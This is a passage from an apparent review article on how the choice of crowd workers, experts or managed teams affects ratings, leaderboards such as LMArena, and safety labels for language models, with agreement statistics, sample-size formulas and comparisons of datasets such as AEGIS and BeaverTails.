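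Single workers were less reliable. The average kappa was 0.47 between two workers and 0.65 between the expert and a single worker. This pattern makes sense if the workers were trying to apply roughly the same standard as the expert but made more mistakes. Voting wouldn't have worked so well if the crowd had consistently understood hostility differently from the expert. In the empathy study, the workers do seem to have understood dismissiveness differently from the professors.

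The two kappas come from samples of different sizes, however, and a sample of 120 comments is small enough that the expert's true rate of agreement with the majority could plausibly be anywhere from about 81% to 93%. The study also had only one expert, so it didn't measure how often experts agree with each other.

The workers also differed from a typical open crowd. Hakimi and colleagues recruited eight proficient German speakers through Prolific and kept six after a qualification test with 50 comments. The six averaged more than 1,300 labels each, which gave them plenty of practice. The comments were much shorter than most chatbot answers, with a median of 14 words in the wider collection.

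### When is an expert the right standard?

Experts can be inconsistent too. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine experts in language technology and the IT industry who had scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and innovativeness. About three months later, they asked experts to rescore some of the proposals. 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, 37.5% rose by one point and 25% fell by one. These percentages are all multiples of one eighth, so the sample may have been very small. No score moved by more than a point, which suggests the experts were uncertain about the exact score and hadn't changed their minds completely.

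The study doesn't report how often the experts agreed with one another, but it has indirect evidence that they scored differently. The researchers asked a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to score proposals without any examples from the expert it was meant to match. Its scores exactly matched one expert's 34% of the time and another's only 2% of the time.

The researchers also adjusted the model to imitate each expert. Adding the expert's written criteria to a description of the expert's background made the imitation worse for seven of the nine experts. One explanation is that experts can't fully describe how they judge, in which case a rubric based on their descriptions would be incomplete. But the experts wrote their criteria after the original scoring, and a stronger model might have used the criteria better.

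If two experts often disagree, a crowd worker can't be expected to agree with both. Studies should therefore report how well experts agree with each other as well as how well the crowd agrees with them, as Kumar and colleagues did. A kappa of 0.33 between the crowd and experts looks very poor compared with perfect agreement, and only somewhat better next to the 0.58 that experts reached among themselves.

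Experts who agree closely with each other can still be wrong about some questions. For six of the questions in the empathy study, the people who had asked for support also rated the replies they received. The crowd agreed with these ratings better than the experts did, with a median kappa of 0.33 compared with 0.11. Kumar and colleagues warn that workers and support seekers may both have been generous out of politeness, which would produce agreement without insight. But the questions were about how a reply would make the recipient feel, so the recipient's own rating seems a better standard than an expert's, even if politeness raised it a little.

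Expert labels are a better standard when the answer depends on knowledge that most people lack, such as whether a dose is dangerous or a proof is valid. They are also a sensible standard when a term has a technical definition, such as "dismissiveness" as taught in a communication course. For length, tone and other matters of taste, a developer who wants to know what users prefer would do better to ask a representative group of users. Expert and crowd labels may both be valid in that case, because they measure different things.

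### Does any study isolate supervision?

The studies compare groups that differ in several ways, and supervision is never the only difference:

| Study | Who labelled the items | Main difference between the groups |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Prolific raters with different levels of education | Education, but the overall kappa combines the groups |
| Kumar and colleagues | Three communication experts and four sets of crowd raters | Subject expertise; one crowd also had training and spot checks |
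| Nakamura and colleagues | Three doctoral students and 165 crowd workers | General education in the field, motivation and familiarity with the codebook |
| Hakimi and colleagues | One expert and six screened crowd workers | Subject expertise |
| Lin and colleagues | Nine experts, with no crowd | None; some experts scored items twice |

None of these studies isolates the effect of supervision. To do that, researchers would need to randomly split equally qualified raters into two groups, give both the same rubric, training and pay, and have a supervisor check and correct only one group's work.

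Nangia's randomised trial came closer to this design, but it combined expert feedback with training and selection, and its participants wrote questions rather than doing rating tasks.

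## Does the choice of raters change which model wins?

The choice of raters can change which model wins. Raters who make random mistakes will usually find the same winner as more careful raters, but they need more comparisons. Raters who share a preference for something other than quality, such as length, can pick a different winner, and more comparisons will only make the wrong result look more certain. A crowd that often disagrees with experts on single items may therefore rank models more accurately than one that agrees with them more often.

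### How random mistakes shrink a lead

Suppose model A gives the better answer in a share *w* of its comparisons with model B, and raters recognise the better answer with probability *p*. A wins a vote if its answer is better and the rater is right, or if its answer is worse and the rater is wrong:

measured share = wp + (1 − w)(1 − p)

If model A is better than model B in 60% of comparisons, raters who are right 90% of the time give A 58% of the votes, and raters who are right 70% of the time give it 54%. A stays ahead as long as raters are right more than half the time. If they are right with probability *p*, their mistakes multiply A's lead over 50% by 2*p* − 1, which is 0.8 for the better raters and 0.4 for the worse ones.

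A smaller lead is harder to tell from luck. Suppose a developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the lead, and accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference between two models that are equally good. It then needs about this many comparisons:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / (4 × (measured share − 0.5)²)

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance.

| How often raters are right | Measured share if A is better in 60% | Comparisons needed if A is better in 60% | Comparisons needed if A is better in 52% |
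|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 196 | 4,900 |
| 90% | 58% | 306 | 7,656 |
| 80% | 56% | 544 | 13,611 |
| 70% | 54% | 1,225 | 30,625 |

In this example, the cheaper raters therefore need four times as many comparisons as the better ones, whether the lead is large or small. When two models are nearly equal, even excellent raters need thousands of comparisons, so the top of a ranking can be fragile. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) cites work by Huang and others in which dropping a handful of votes changed the top-ranked model.

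Having several raters judge each comparison uses labels less efficiently here. Taking the majority vote of three of the weakest raters would raise accuracy from 70% to 78%, so about 608 comparisons would be enough. But those would take more than 1,800 judgements, compared with 1,225 with one rater per comparison. A developer with plenty of prompts should usually buy more comparisons rather than more votes on each.

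### The expert check of Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, is a free website that ranks models by public vote. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for one of them, calls a tie or marks both as bad. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula, which developers also use for reward models. Unlike paid workers on a crowd platform, the voters are volunteers who choose their own prompts, but nobody trains or supervises either group.

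Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, compared these votes with expert judgements. They sampled 160 votes comparing GPT-4 Turbo with Llama 2 13B, and others comparing GPT-4 Turbo with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The experts were graduate students at Berkeley, who judged the same answers without knowing which model wrote them. The students checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each comparison.

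| GPT-4 Turbo's opponent | Win rate from visitors | Win rate from expert 1 | Win rate from expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 81.2% | 89.4% | 86.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.3% | 82.5% | 89.4% |

Visitors and experts all put GPT-4 Turbo well ahead, but its lead was smaller among visitors, which is the effect random mistakes would have. Visitors disagreed with an expert on 17% to 27% of comparisons, but their win rates differed by only 6 to 13 percentage points, so many of the disagreements must have cancelled out. Chiang and colleagues attribute the visitors' lower agreement mostly to mistakes and overlooked factual errors. The experts also differed from each other, by about seven percentage points on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

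GPT-4 Turbo was so much better than its opponents in this test that only a very strong bias could have reversed the order. The test therefore can't show whether visitors and experts would agree about two models of similar quality. It also compares hurried volunteers with educated people who had time and instructions to check facts, so it provides little evidence about whether a supervisor would have helped.

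### How a shared preference reverses the order

Suppose again that A is better in 60% of comparisons, but B writes longer answers. Raters always choose B's answer when it is better, but when A's is better, they still choose B's 30% of the time because it is longer. A then gets only 42% of the votes (0.6 × 0.7), and about 306 comparisons would be enough to conclude, wrongly, that B is the better model.

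These raters are right in 82% of comparisons but still pick the wrong winner. The raters in the earlier example, who were right only 70% of the time, picked the right one because their mistakes didn't favour either model. A developer choosing between two pools of raters therefore needs to know whether each pool's mistakes favour one model, as well as how often the pool agrees with an expert. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, treat random error as a problem of reliability and systematic error as a problem of validity.

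Wu and Aji (2023) compared crowd workers with experts in *Style Over Substance*. They had GPT-4 write twelve kinds of answer to 40 general questions, some correct and others with deliberate errors of fact or language, in versions of about 100 and 50 words. On Mechanical Turk, 377 American workers with a success rate of at least 99% chose the better of two answers or declared a tie. Twenty experts judged a sample of the comparisons under the same instructions. The experts had master's degrees from English-speaking countries but did not specialize in the subjects of the questions.

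The researchers treated each kind of answer as a player in the Elo system, which comes from chess. Each player starts at 1,000 points, and one rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their games.

| Kind of answer | Crowd's Elo rating | Experts' Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Long, correct | 1,091 | 1,162 |
| Long, several major factual errors | 1,025 | 892 |
| Short, correct | 970 | 1,029 |
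| Short, several major factual errors | 937 | 832 |

When the answers were equally long, the crowd ranked them correctly but with a smaller gap than the experts did. The crowd's ratings imply that the long correct answer would beat the long one with major errors 59% of the time, compared with 83% for the experts' ratings. When length differed, the crowd reversed the experts' order. Its ratings imply that a long answer with major errors would beat a short correct one 58% of the time, compared with 31% for the experts'. The major errors were obvious, and one answer recommended ten cups of coffee a day to deal with stress.

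A rater could reasonably prefer a longer answer for its detail, so Wu and Aji also asked about accuracy separately. The crowd still scored short answers with major errors (955) about the same as short correct ones (963), while the experts scored them about 250 points apart. A more precise question doesn't help much if raters aren't checking facts. The survey *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) had already cited research in which Mechanical Turk workers tended to judge the form of a text more than its content.

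The size of the experts' advantage is uncertain because they judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons. They also shared the preference for longer answers to some extent, and GPT-4 had the strongest length bias of all the judges.

### Translators and crowd workers rank the same systems

People have been evaluating machine translation for longer than they have chatbots, and it provides one of the clearest cases of two groups of raters ranking the same systems. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers and professional translators to score news translations on the same scale from 0 to 6. For each of two language pairs, they compared ten sets of translations, two or three by people and the rest by machines.

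For English to German translation, the two groups ranked the seven machine systems in the same order, except for two neighbouring systems with nearly equal scores. But the crowd's averages for all ten sets ran from 4.85 to 5.31, while the professionals' ran from 3.32 to 5.16, a range about four times as wide. A developer who only wanted to rank the machine systems could have used the crowd, given enough ratings.

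The crowd made a more serious mistake when it ranked one human translation, which linguists had deliberately paraphrased as freely as possible, below two machine systems. The professionals ranked it above every machine system. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers prefer literal translations because they are easier to rate. Other raters may share this preference. A mixed group of researchers and translators had ranked the paraphrased translation last in the official evaluation for an annual translation contest, though they used a different method.

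For Chinese-to-English translation, the choice of raters did change the winner. The crowd gave its highest score to a machine system, THUNLP, and ranked one of the two human translations below five machines. The professionals ranked both human translations clearly above the best machine, and four machines above THUNLP. The crowd's seven highest average scores were all between 5.03 and 5.11, so chance may explain part of its ranking. Still, anyone who relied on the crowd's ratings would have concluded that machines had caught up with human translators.

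In 2018, researchers claimed that machine translation had reached parity with human translation, after an evaluation with bilingual crowd workers. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) questioned that choice of raters, because the studies that supported crowdsourcing had tested older and weaker systems. The same concern applies to older studies of chatbots.

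Some of the professionals' advantage over the crowd probably comes from practice and averaging rather than expertise. Six professionals worked on each language pair, so each of them scored thousands of passages. Every passage also had three professional ratings but only one from the crowd.

The paper's best-known result, a low correlation between the contest's official rankings and those of professional translators, is harder to attribute to the raters because the task also differed. The professionals used a method called MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), in which they marked every error and its severity. A major error usually counted for five points and a minor error for one. The contest's raters had instead given a single overall score.

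Even this careful method needs a lot of data to rank similar systems. Freitag and colleagues estimated that getting close to the ranking from their full data would take about 950 ratings per system for English to German and 3,700 for Chinese to English. They also found that comparisons were more accurate when raters scored the same passages from every system, and more accurate still when the same people scored them. This is easier to arrange with a stable team than with a crowd whose members come and go.

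### Scores given one at a time

Crowd ratings can also fail to distinguish two systems because each worker uses the scale differently. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, collected ratings of 200 short stories by people and 200 by GPT-2, whose stories often went off topic. Three Mechanical Turk workers rated each story from 1 to 5 on grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and enjoyment. Three English teachers rated the same stories.

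| Raters and method | Coherence, human | Coherence, GPT-2 | Relevance, human | Relevance, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd, one story at a time | 3.92–4.11 | 3.82 | 3.46–3.71 | 3.44 |
| Crowd, both stories side by side | 3.83 | 3.39 | 3.49 | 2.70 |
| Teachers, one story at a time | 4.38 | 3.73 | 3.82 | 2.54 |

The ranges come from three groups of workers who had passed the same filters and rated the human stories on different days. A researcher who ran the task only once could have concluded that GPT-2 writes slightly more grammatical English than people, if the human stories were rated on the second day, or slightly more enjoyable stories, if they were rated on the first.

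When the workers saw the two kinds of story side by side, they clearly preferred the human stories on coherence, relevance and enjoyment, though by smaller margins than the teachers did. Changing the task produced the right ranking without better raters. This is a good reason to compare models directly instead of averaging scores that different people gave to each model.

The teachers rated human stories above GPT-2's even when they rated the two sets separately, a week apart. Karpinska and colleagues got similar results from three other teachers on Upwork. *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023) later reported that a new group of teachers also clearly preferred human stories on everything but grammar. Expertise isn't the only explanation for the difference between teachers and crowd workers, though. The teachers said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle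 on a standard, but most crowd workers rated only one or two. Many workers also rushed. About 42% of the crowd's ratings came from people who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a story, while teachers spent an average of 70 seconds on a human story and 87 on one by GPT-2.

Raters' standards can also rise over months. Chen and colleagues studied 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that had not changed. In fourteen pairs with many votes in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, and it rose in every pair. But the share of decisive votes that went to the stronger model stayed flat in 2024, so the rising standard didn't change which model visitors preferred.

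Chen and colleagues found the same rise among returning voters, whom they identified by an anonymised code based on their network address, so it did not happen only because pickier people had joined the site. A managed team may therefore become stricter too, even if nobody joins or leaves. A developer that scores each new model out of five could mistake its raters' rising standards for a lack of improvement in its models.

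Developers can correct for changes in raters' strictness by including some answers from old, unchanged models in every round. Chen and colleagues estimated each month's change in strictness from votes on other models' pairs and subtracted it from the results for the pairs they were studying. This reduced the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 to 0.19 percentage points a month. The votes are now more than two years old, but the method doesn't depend on which models a developer uses.

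### What LMArena's critics found

The main criticism of LMArena concerns its rules more than its voters. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million comparisons of 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. They report that the site let a few large companies test many unreleased versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before it released Llama 4.

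Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if every vote is honest. Suppose 27 versions of a model are equally good, and each gets a score with a random error of about five points. The highest score will be roughly ten points too high on average. A rival that submits only one model gets no such inflation. Expert raters would produce the same distortion under the same rules, and a larger one if they cast fewer votes, because each score would contain more random error.

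Another complaint, which does bear on the choice of raters, is that companies receive prompts and votes from the Arena comparisons in which their models appear. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of all the data. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training data from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of that gain may be real improvement on the kinds of questions Arena users ask. But a model can also learn what this one group of voters likes, which raises its score more than its usefulness to anyone else.

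Managed teams can have the same problem. In 2019, OpenAI's researchers warned against evaluating a model with the raters whose preferences it had learned to satisfy. If a developer uses one team for both training and evaluation, the model will learn any tastes the team shares and then score higher for matching them. Using separate raters for the final evaluation would help, unless they have learned the same habits from the same rubric and supervisor.

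Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 models were no longer being actively compared, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired. Bradley-Terry scores are meaningful only if results from different times and against different opponents are comparable, which becomes doubtful if models leave while the mix of prompts changes.

Several of these researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of its models appeared less often than they expected. They disclose this, and they accept that private testing can have legitimate uses. In December 2024 the site's organisers published a policy promising consistent sampling, but Singh and colleagues say the disparities continued. Their estimates of who received how much data still come from a competitor that wanted the leaderboard to change.

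### Whose preferences should decide the winner?

Whether a vote for the longer answer is a mistake depends on what the ranking is for. In slides about the project, Chiang and colleagues call human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric". If users are happier with longer answers, a leaderboard of user satisfaction should reward length. But a user who likes a confident answer may like it less after learning that it is false, and a vote cast right after reading can't reflect that change.

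LMArena's voters aren't a random sample of users. Chiang and colleagues expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models, and acknowledged that these voters' prompts may not resemble professional use. Their study also measured helpfulness but not safety. A vetted panel could correct the mix of voters with quotas for age, occupation or country, but it wouldn't ensure that they check facts.

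A vendor that sells access to a panel or to experts has an interest in saying its raters produce a better ranking. A developer can test this on its own models by giving a crowd and the vendor's raters the same few hundred comparisons and looking at each model's share of the votes. If the crowd picks the same winner by a smaller margin, more crowd comparisons may be all the developer needs. The developer should then look separately at the comparisons in which the model that lost overall wrote the longer answer. If the crowd's winner changes there and the vendor's raters' winner doesn't, the likely cause is that crowd raters share a preference for longer answers.

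## Which raters should label safety?

A safety label can record either whether an answer breaks the developer's policy or whether people would find it harmful. Suppose a chatbot writes a joke about a religious custom, and the policy allows jokes about beliefs but bans insults to believers. A rater who knows the policy may correctly mark the joke as permitted, while many believers would correctly report that it offends them.

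Röttger and colleagues call labelling outputs against a policy a prescriptive task, which suits a trained team. Finding out what people consider harmful is a descriptive task, and it needs raters from a suitable range of backgrounds.

### Trained teams that apply a policy

NVIDIA's safety data come from a closely managed team. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024), in *AEGIS*, describe how 12 raters in the United States labelled about 26,500 prompts and chatbot conversations. The raters sorted unsafe items into categories such as violence, harassment and criminal planning. Anything else was "Safe" or, if there was too little context to decide, "Needs Caution". The work ran as follows:

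1. At least three raters labelled each item without looking at one another's answers.
2. Two or three times a week, the team's leaders rechecked at least 15 of every 100 finished items and sent each rater corrections with short explanations.
3. Between batches, raters got at least one full working day to correct their own labels.
4. About every two weeks, the whole team met for training on common mistakes.

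The team produced 86,736 labels, or about 7,200 for each of its 12 places, so its members had plenty of practice. They agreed about 74% of the time, but Ghosh and colleagues don't explain whether agreeing meant choosing the same category or only the same verdict of safe or unsafe. Given how often each label appears in the data, 74% agreement would be a kappa of roughly 0.68 for categories, but only about 0.45 for safe against everything else.

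The follow-up paper, *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025), gives the same number of labels and the same 74%, so it isn't a second measurement. It also shows one benefit of listening to raters. When no category fitted, raters could choose "Other" and describe the harm in their own words, and the researchers turned these notes into nine more categories, including fraud and malware. Listing the extra categories slightly improved the classifier they trained on the data. A crowd task can include a text box too, but someone has to read the replies and revise the policy.

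*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used a larger workforce to label questions and answers for 14 kinds of harm. Its more than 70 raters, whom the paper calls "crowdworkers", were closer to a managed team than to an open crowd. All of them had a college-level education and good English, and a quality-control department rechecked their labels and stayed in regular contact with the researchers. In the larger version of the data set, each answer got an average of 3.3 labels.

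These raters agreed on whether an answer was safe 81.7% of the time, a kappa of about 0.63 by the same rough correction. When they had to choose the less harmful of two answers, agreement fell to 60.9%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The second task should have been easier in one respect, because the researchers required raters to rank every safe answer above every unsafe one. The same people, under the same management, were fairly consistent at judging whether an answer was safe but poor at ranking harms. A developer that needs policy labels should ask raters to judge each answer separately instead of comparing answers.

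Most of the prompts in *BeaverTails* came from an earlier Anthropic project, which Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) describe in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. Crowd workers tried to provoke a model into harmful behaviour, and other workers reviewed some of the transcripts. The reviewers often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded. Success was loosely defined, and they had no list of harms to check against, so their disagreement isn't good evidence about how well a crowd applies a detailed policy.

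### Models now make many of the labels

Several later projects gave much of the labelling to language models. For *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) had a team of more than 28 people work with AI to label 265,000 questions and answers for 19 kinds of harm and three levels of severity. They report that this made the labels more consistent than those in *BeaverTails*. However, if raters see a model's suggestion before they decide, their agreement partly measures how often they accept it.

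*WildGuard* (Han, Rao and colleagues, 2024) relied on people mainly for its test set. Ghosh and colleagues report that GPT-4 generated 85% of the training data. They couldn't use this data commercially, so for *AEGIS2.0* they had three other models vote on whether each answer was safe. But they chose those models and their instructions by how closely their labels matched WildGuard's, so the new labels may have inherited some of GPT-4's labelling tendencies. They also tested their classifier on WildGuard's test set, where shared tendencies could raise its score.

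*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) used people only to audit labels from GPT-4o, which judged 60,000 answers by ten models to prompts in 12 South Asian languages. Many of the prompts were about caste, religion or politics. Eighteen bilingual employees then labelled a 5% sample, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements. The average agreement between their labels and GPT-4o's was a kappa of 0.64. Agreement was highest for harmful instructions (0.71) and lowest for deliberately ambiguous prompts (0.56), and it was higher in Hindi (0.69) than in Nepali (0.57).

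A separate check of 400 answers found 33 unsafe ones that GPT-4o had marked safe and 15 harmless ones that it had marked unsafe. An audit like this shows how many errors of each kind the model makes. A developer worried about missed harms would want people to recheck a sample of the "safe" labels in particular.

Raters in audits of this kind need to know the language and the local insults, even though they are only applying a policy. A team like NVIDIA's, however well trained, couldn't reliably recognise a caste slur in Odia. But with 18 people for 12 languages, the human standard for some languages may be one person's judgement. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri describe 0.67 as the agreement between raters in one place and as the weighted kappa between raters and GPT-4o in another, so it's unclear how consistent the raters were with one another.

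### When the rule causes the error

Suppose a user asks how to post a bomb to a friend, and the chatbot refuses to help. In *BeaverTails*, raters judged whether the answer neutralised the risk in the question, so they would label this exchange safe. In *AEGIS*, raters judged the whole conversation, so they could label it unsafe because of the request alone. The two teams could therefore give the same refusal opposite labels even if each labelled consistently.

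Ghosh and colleagues ran into this problem when they wanted a classifier that could judge a chatbot's answers separately from users' requests. Their raters had followed the instructions, but the instructions were to judge whole conversations, so the researchers needed the three models' votes. When they trained a version of the classifier on the raters' verdicts instead, its F1 score for judging answers fell from 0.75 to 0.51 on one test and from 0.79 to 0.52 on another. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed harms and false alarms.) More audits wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the auditors were checking against the same instructions.

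The developer also has to decide how to treat doubtful cases. About 13% of the items in *AEGIS* were labelled "Needs Caution". The researchers trained one classifier that treated these as unsafe and another that treated them as safe. On a public test set from OpenAI, the stricter classifier scored 0.68 and the more permissive one 0.77. On NVIDIA's own test set, the stricter one scored 0.85 and the more permissive one 0.76. The raters' labels and everything else were the same for both classifiers, so the treatment of doubtful items changed the score by 0.09 on each test set, in opposite directions.

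Instructions can also mix judging a text against the policy with reacting to it personally. The guidelines in *AEGIS* define each harm and give examples, but they also tell raters to notice whether a text makes them uncomfortable. Raters who follow that advice will differ according to what disturbs them, and a supervisor may then correct an honest reaction as if it were a mistake. In *IndicSafe*, the labels overlap, so two careful raters could follow the rules and still choose different ones. An appropriate refusal counts as "Safe", but there is also a separate "Refusal" label. Raters must choose "Ambiguous" when unsure, yet "Unsafe" if an answer seems 60% likely to be unsafe.

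### An untrained crowd

In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) asked 34 Mechanical Turk workers to label 1,000 posts on X about the 2024 American election. Three workers read each post and decided whether it contained conspiracy claims, sensationalism, hate speech, speculation or satire. The workers had a short definition of each category but no training, and labelled only 88 posts each on average.

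At first, some workers ticked every category or none. This stopped after the researchers required the platform's "master" qualification, more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 95%. Agreement between workers remained low, with an average kappa of 0.43 for conspiracy claims, 0.32 for hate speech, 0.23 for sensationalism, 0.21 for speculation and 0.16 for satire. Workers gave the same answer on satire 92% of the time, but mostly because they agreed that a post wasn't satirical.

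| Study | Who labelled | What they labelled | Checks | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AEGIS* | 12 trained raters | Prompts and chatbot conversations | Audits, feedback, regular training | About 74% between raters |
| *BeaverTails* | More than 70 educated raters | Questions with chatbot answers | Quality-control department | 81.7% between raters on safe or unsafe |
| *IndicSafe* | 18 bilingual employees | Chatbot answers in 12 languages | Senior reviewer | Kappa of 0.64 with GPT-4o |
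| *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* | 34 Mechanical Turk workers | Posts on X | Filters on past work | Kappa of 0.16–0.43 between raters |

This table doesn't establish that managed teams label better than crowds, because none of the studies gave the same items to both. The election workers judged posts written by people rather than chatbot answers, and "speculation" is a vaguer category than "illegal weapons". Six language models given the same definitions also agreed most about conspiracy claims and least about satire, so some categories were probably harder for anyone to apply.

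Still, a trained team would probably do better on policy labels, mostly because of its guidelines and practice. Detailed guidelines alone made Röttger's crowd workers much more consistent, so a small group of returning crowd workers with the same guidelines and practice might do as well as the team.

### Do people from different backgrounds see different harms?

In 2023, *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* analysed safety labels from 252 raters in the United States and India. The labels came from DICES, the Google project that recruited raters to fill quotas by age and ethnicity. Ethnicity, gender and age together helped to predict whether a rater would call a conversation unsafe. The combined effect of ethnicity and gender was particularly strong among South Asian and East Asian women. An analysis that compared only women with men, or only one ethnic group with another, could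 miss this pattern.

Some conversations are so plainly harmful or harmless that nearly all raters agree on the label, whatever their background. Background matters more for the cases in between, which are the ones where developers most want human judgement.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited a wider range of people through Prolific for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. The 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, held about 8,000 conversations with 21 language models and scored the answers. Which models ranked highest depended partly on which participants the researchers included. But the participants wrote their own prompts, so groups may have differed in what they asked as well as in what they liked. DICES is better evidence on whether groups judge answers differently, because its raters judged the same conversations. PRISM also measures preferences in general, and someone may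 dislike an answer without thinking it harmful.

*Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to comparing the two kinds of safety rater. In the study, 630 raters, balanced across 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, labelled about 1,000 AI-generated images. The groups disagreed about how severe the harms were. Their labels as a whole also differed substantially from those of specialists trained on particular safety policies.

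The groups in that contrast differed in background as well as policy training, and they rated images, so it can't show how much training alone changes labels for text. It does show that a developer can't use policy specialists as a stand-in for the public. A developer also can't rely on a diverse pool that hasn't studied the policy to judge whether a model complies with it.

The election study also compared workers by their politics. The more conservative workers were somewhat more likely to label posts as hate speech and somewhat less likely to label them as speculation. Wang and colleagues report these patterns as statistically significant, but they tested about 3,000 judgements as if each came from a different person. The judgements came from 34 workers, only six of whom described themselves as conservative or very conservative. If one of those six used the "hate speech" label freely for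 reasons unrelated to politics, that person's roughly 88 judgements could produce much of the pattern.

A better test would shuffle the political labels among the 34 people many times, keeping each person's judgements together. If random shuffles often produced differences as large as the real one, the data couldn't support a conclusion about ideology. In general, studies of rater background need many people, and extra judgements from the same few people don't help much.

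### Whose views does a small team represent?

About half of the contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT, 19 people, answered a voluntary survey about themselves. Ouyang and colleagues report that 22% of them were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35, nobody was over 64, and nearly 90% had a university degree. The group was international, but it didn't resemble the population of any country or the users of a chatbot sold around the world.

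The 12 raters for *AEGIS* all lived in the United States, and eight had a background in creative writing. Ghosh and colleagues describe them as varied in ethnicity, religion, age and social status, but 12 people can't represent many groups. If a group makes up 10% of the population, a random team of 12 has a 28% chance of including nobody from it (0.9¹²). If the team includes only one member of the group, the group's labels reflect only that person's habits.

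A small team also measures public opinion imprecisely. Suppose 30% of users would find an answer harmful. In a random sample of 12 people, the share who say so could easily be from about 5% to 55%. With 104 people, as in the smaller DICES collection, the likely range is about 21% to 39%.

Majority voting can then hide the disagreement. If three random people label the answer and the developer keeps the majority label, the result will be "safe" 78% of the time. The final data would contain no sign that nearly a third of users object. This would happen with either a crowd or a managed team.

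If a developer trains raters to agree, it will learn little about public opinion from them, even if it chose 500 people to match the population. A diverse pool without that training can still be unrepresentative, because people who sign up for Prolific have chosen to do online studies, and quotas for age and ethnicity don't guarantee a mix of religions, politics or disabilities. Averaging everyone's ratings is also a problem. If a slur targets 2% of the population, the average gives almost no weight to the people it harms, who may be the only ones to recognise it. A developer could instead look at each group's ratings separately and investigate any output that most of one group calls harmful.

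Turning each group's ratings directly into policy would give every group a veto, and a chatbot that avoided whatever any group disliked would refuse to discuss religion, contraception or the history of most wars. The ratings are still worth collecting, because the people who write the policy need to know who objects and how strongly.

### Separating disagreement from carelessness

The main argument against using a crowd to measure disagreement is that some of the disagreement isn't real. A worker who clicks at random will differ from everyone else, and the data will look as if opinions vary. A managed team makes fewer such mistakes, but its training removes honest differences along with carelessness.

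Repeated ratings can help to separate the two. If a rater labels the same answer twice, some weeks apart, and the label changes, the likely cause is a slip or real uncertainty. If two raters each stick to their own label, they probably hold different views. Suppose each rater has a fixed opinion on whether an answer is harmful, and occasionally gives the wrong label by accident. If slips are independent and equally common in both directions, then:

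difference of opinion = (B − W) / (1 − 2W)

Here B is how often two different raters disagree, and W is how often one rater disagrees with his or her own earlier label.

| Two raters disagree (B) | One rater changes label (W) | Estimated difference of opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 25% |
| 30% | 20% | 17% |
| 30% | 28% | 5% |

A buyer who saw only the 30% couldn't tell these pools apart. In the top row, most of the disagreement is probably real, and forcing raters to agree would discard information. In the bottom row, almost all of it is noise, and the buyer needs more attentive workers or a clearer form.

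The test doesn't need many repeats from each person. If 30 raters each label 20 answers a second time, the buyer gets 600 pairs of labels, enough to estimate W to within about two or three percentage points. The raters have to come back, which is simple with a managed team, usually possible on a vetted panel and much harder on an open marketplace.

Repeated ratings only partly solve the problem because some poor work is consistent. A worker who marks everything "safe" never changes a label and will look like someone with firm opinions, so a buyer needs to screen for such workers before using the formula, as the DICES researchers did. A rater who has misunderstood the question will also repeat the same mistake, so it helps to ask for a short reason on some items. Raters may also remember their earlier answer, which makes W too low, or sincerely change their minds, which makes it too high.

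With a large pool, a researcher can also test whether differences between demographic groups are real, even if nobody rates an item twice. The researcher splits each group in half at random and checks whether the groups differ in the same ways in both halves. Random clicking wouldn't produce the same pattern twice, so a pattern that reappears is probably real. This works best if everyone rates the same items, as in the smaller DICES collection.

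A developer that collects both kinds of label will find that they conflict on some answers. If the policy team passes an answer that many people in one group call harmful, the developer should first check whether the team missed something the policy already bans, such as an unfamiliar slur. Training could fix that kind of rater error. If the answer complies with the policy, the raters were right to pass it, and the people who wrote the policy have to decide whether to change it.

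## Do paid raters hand the work to AI?

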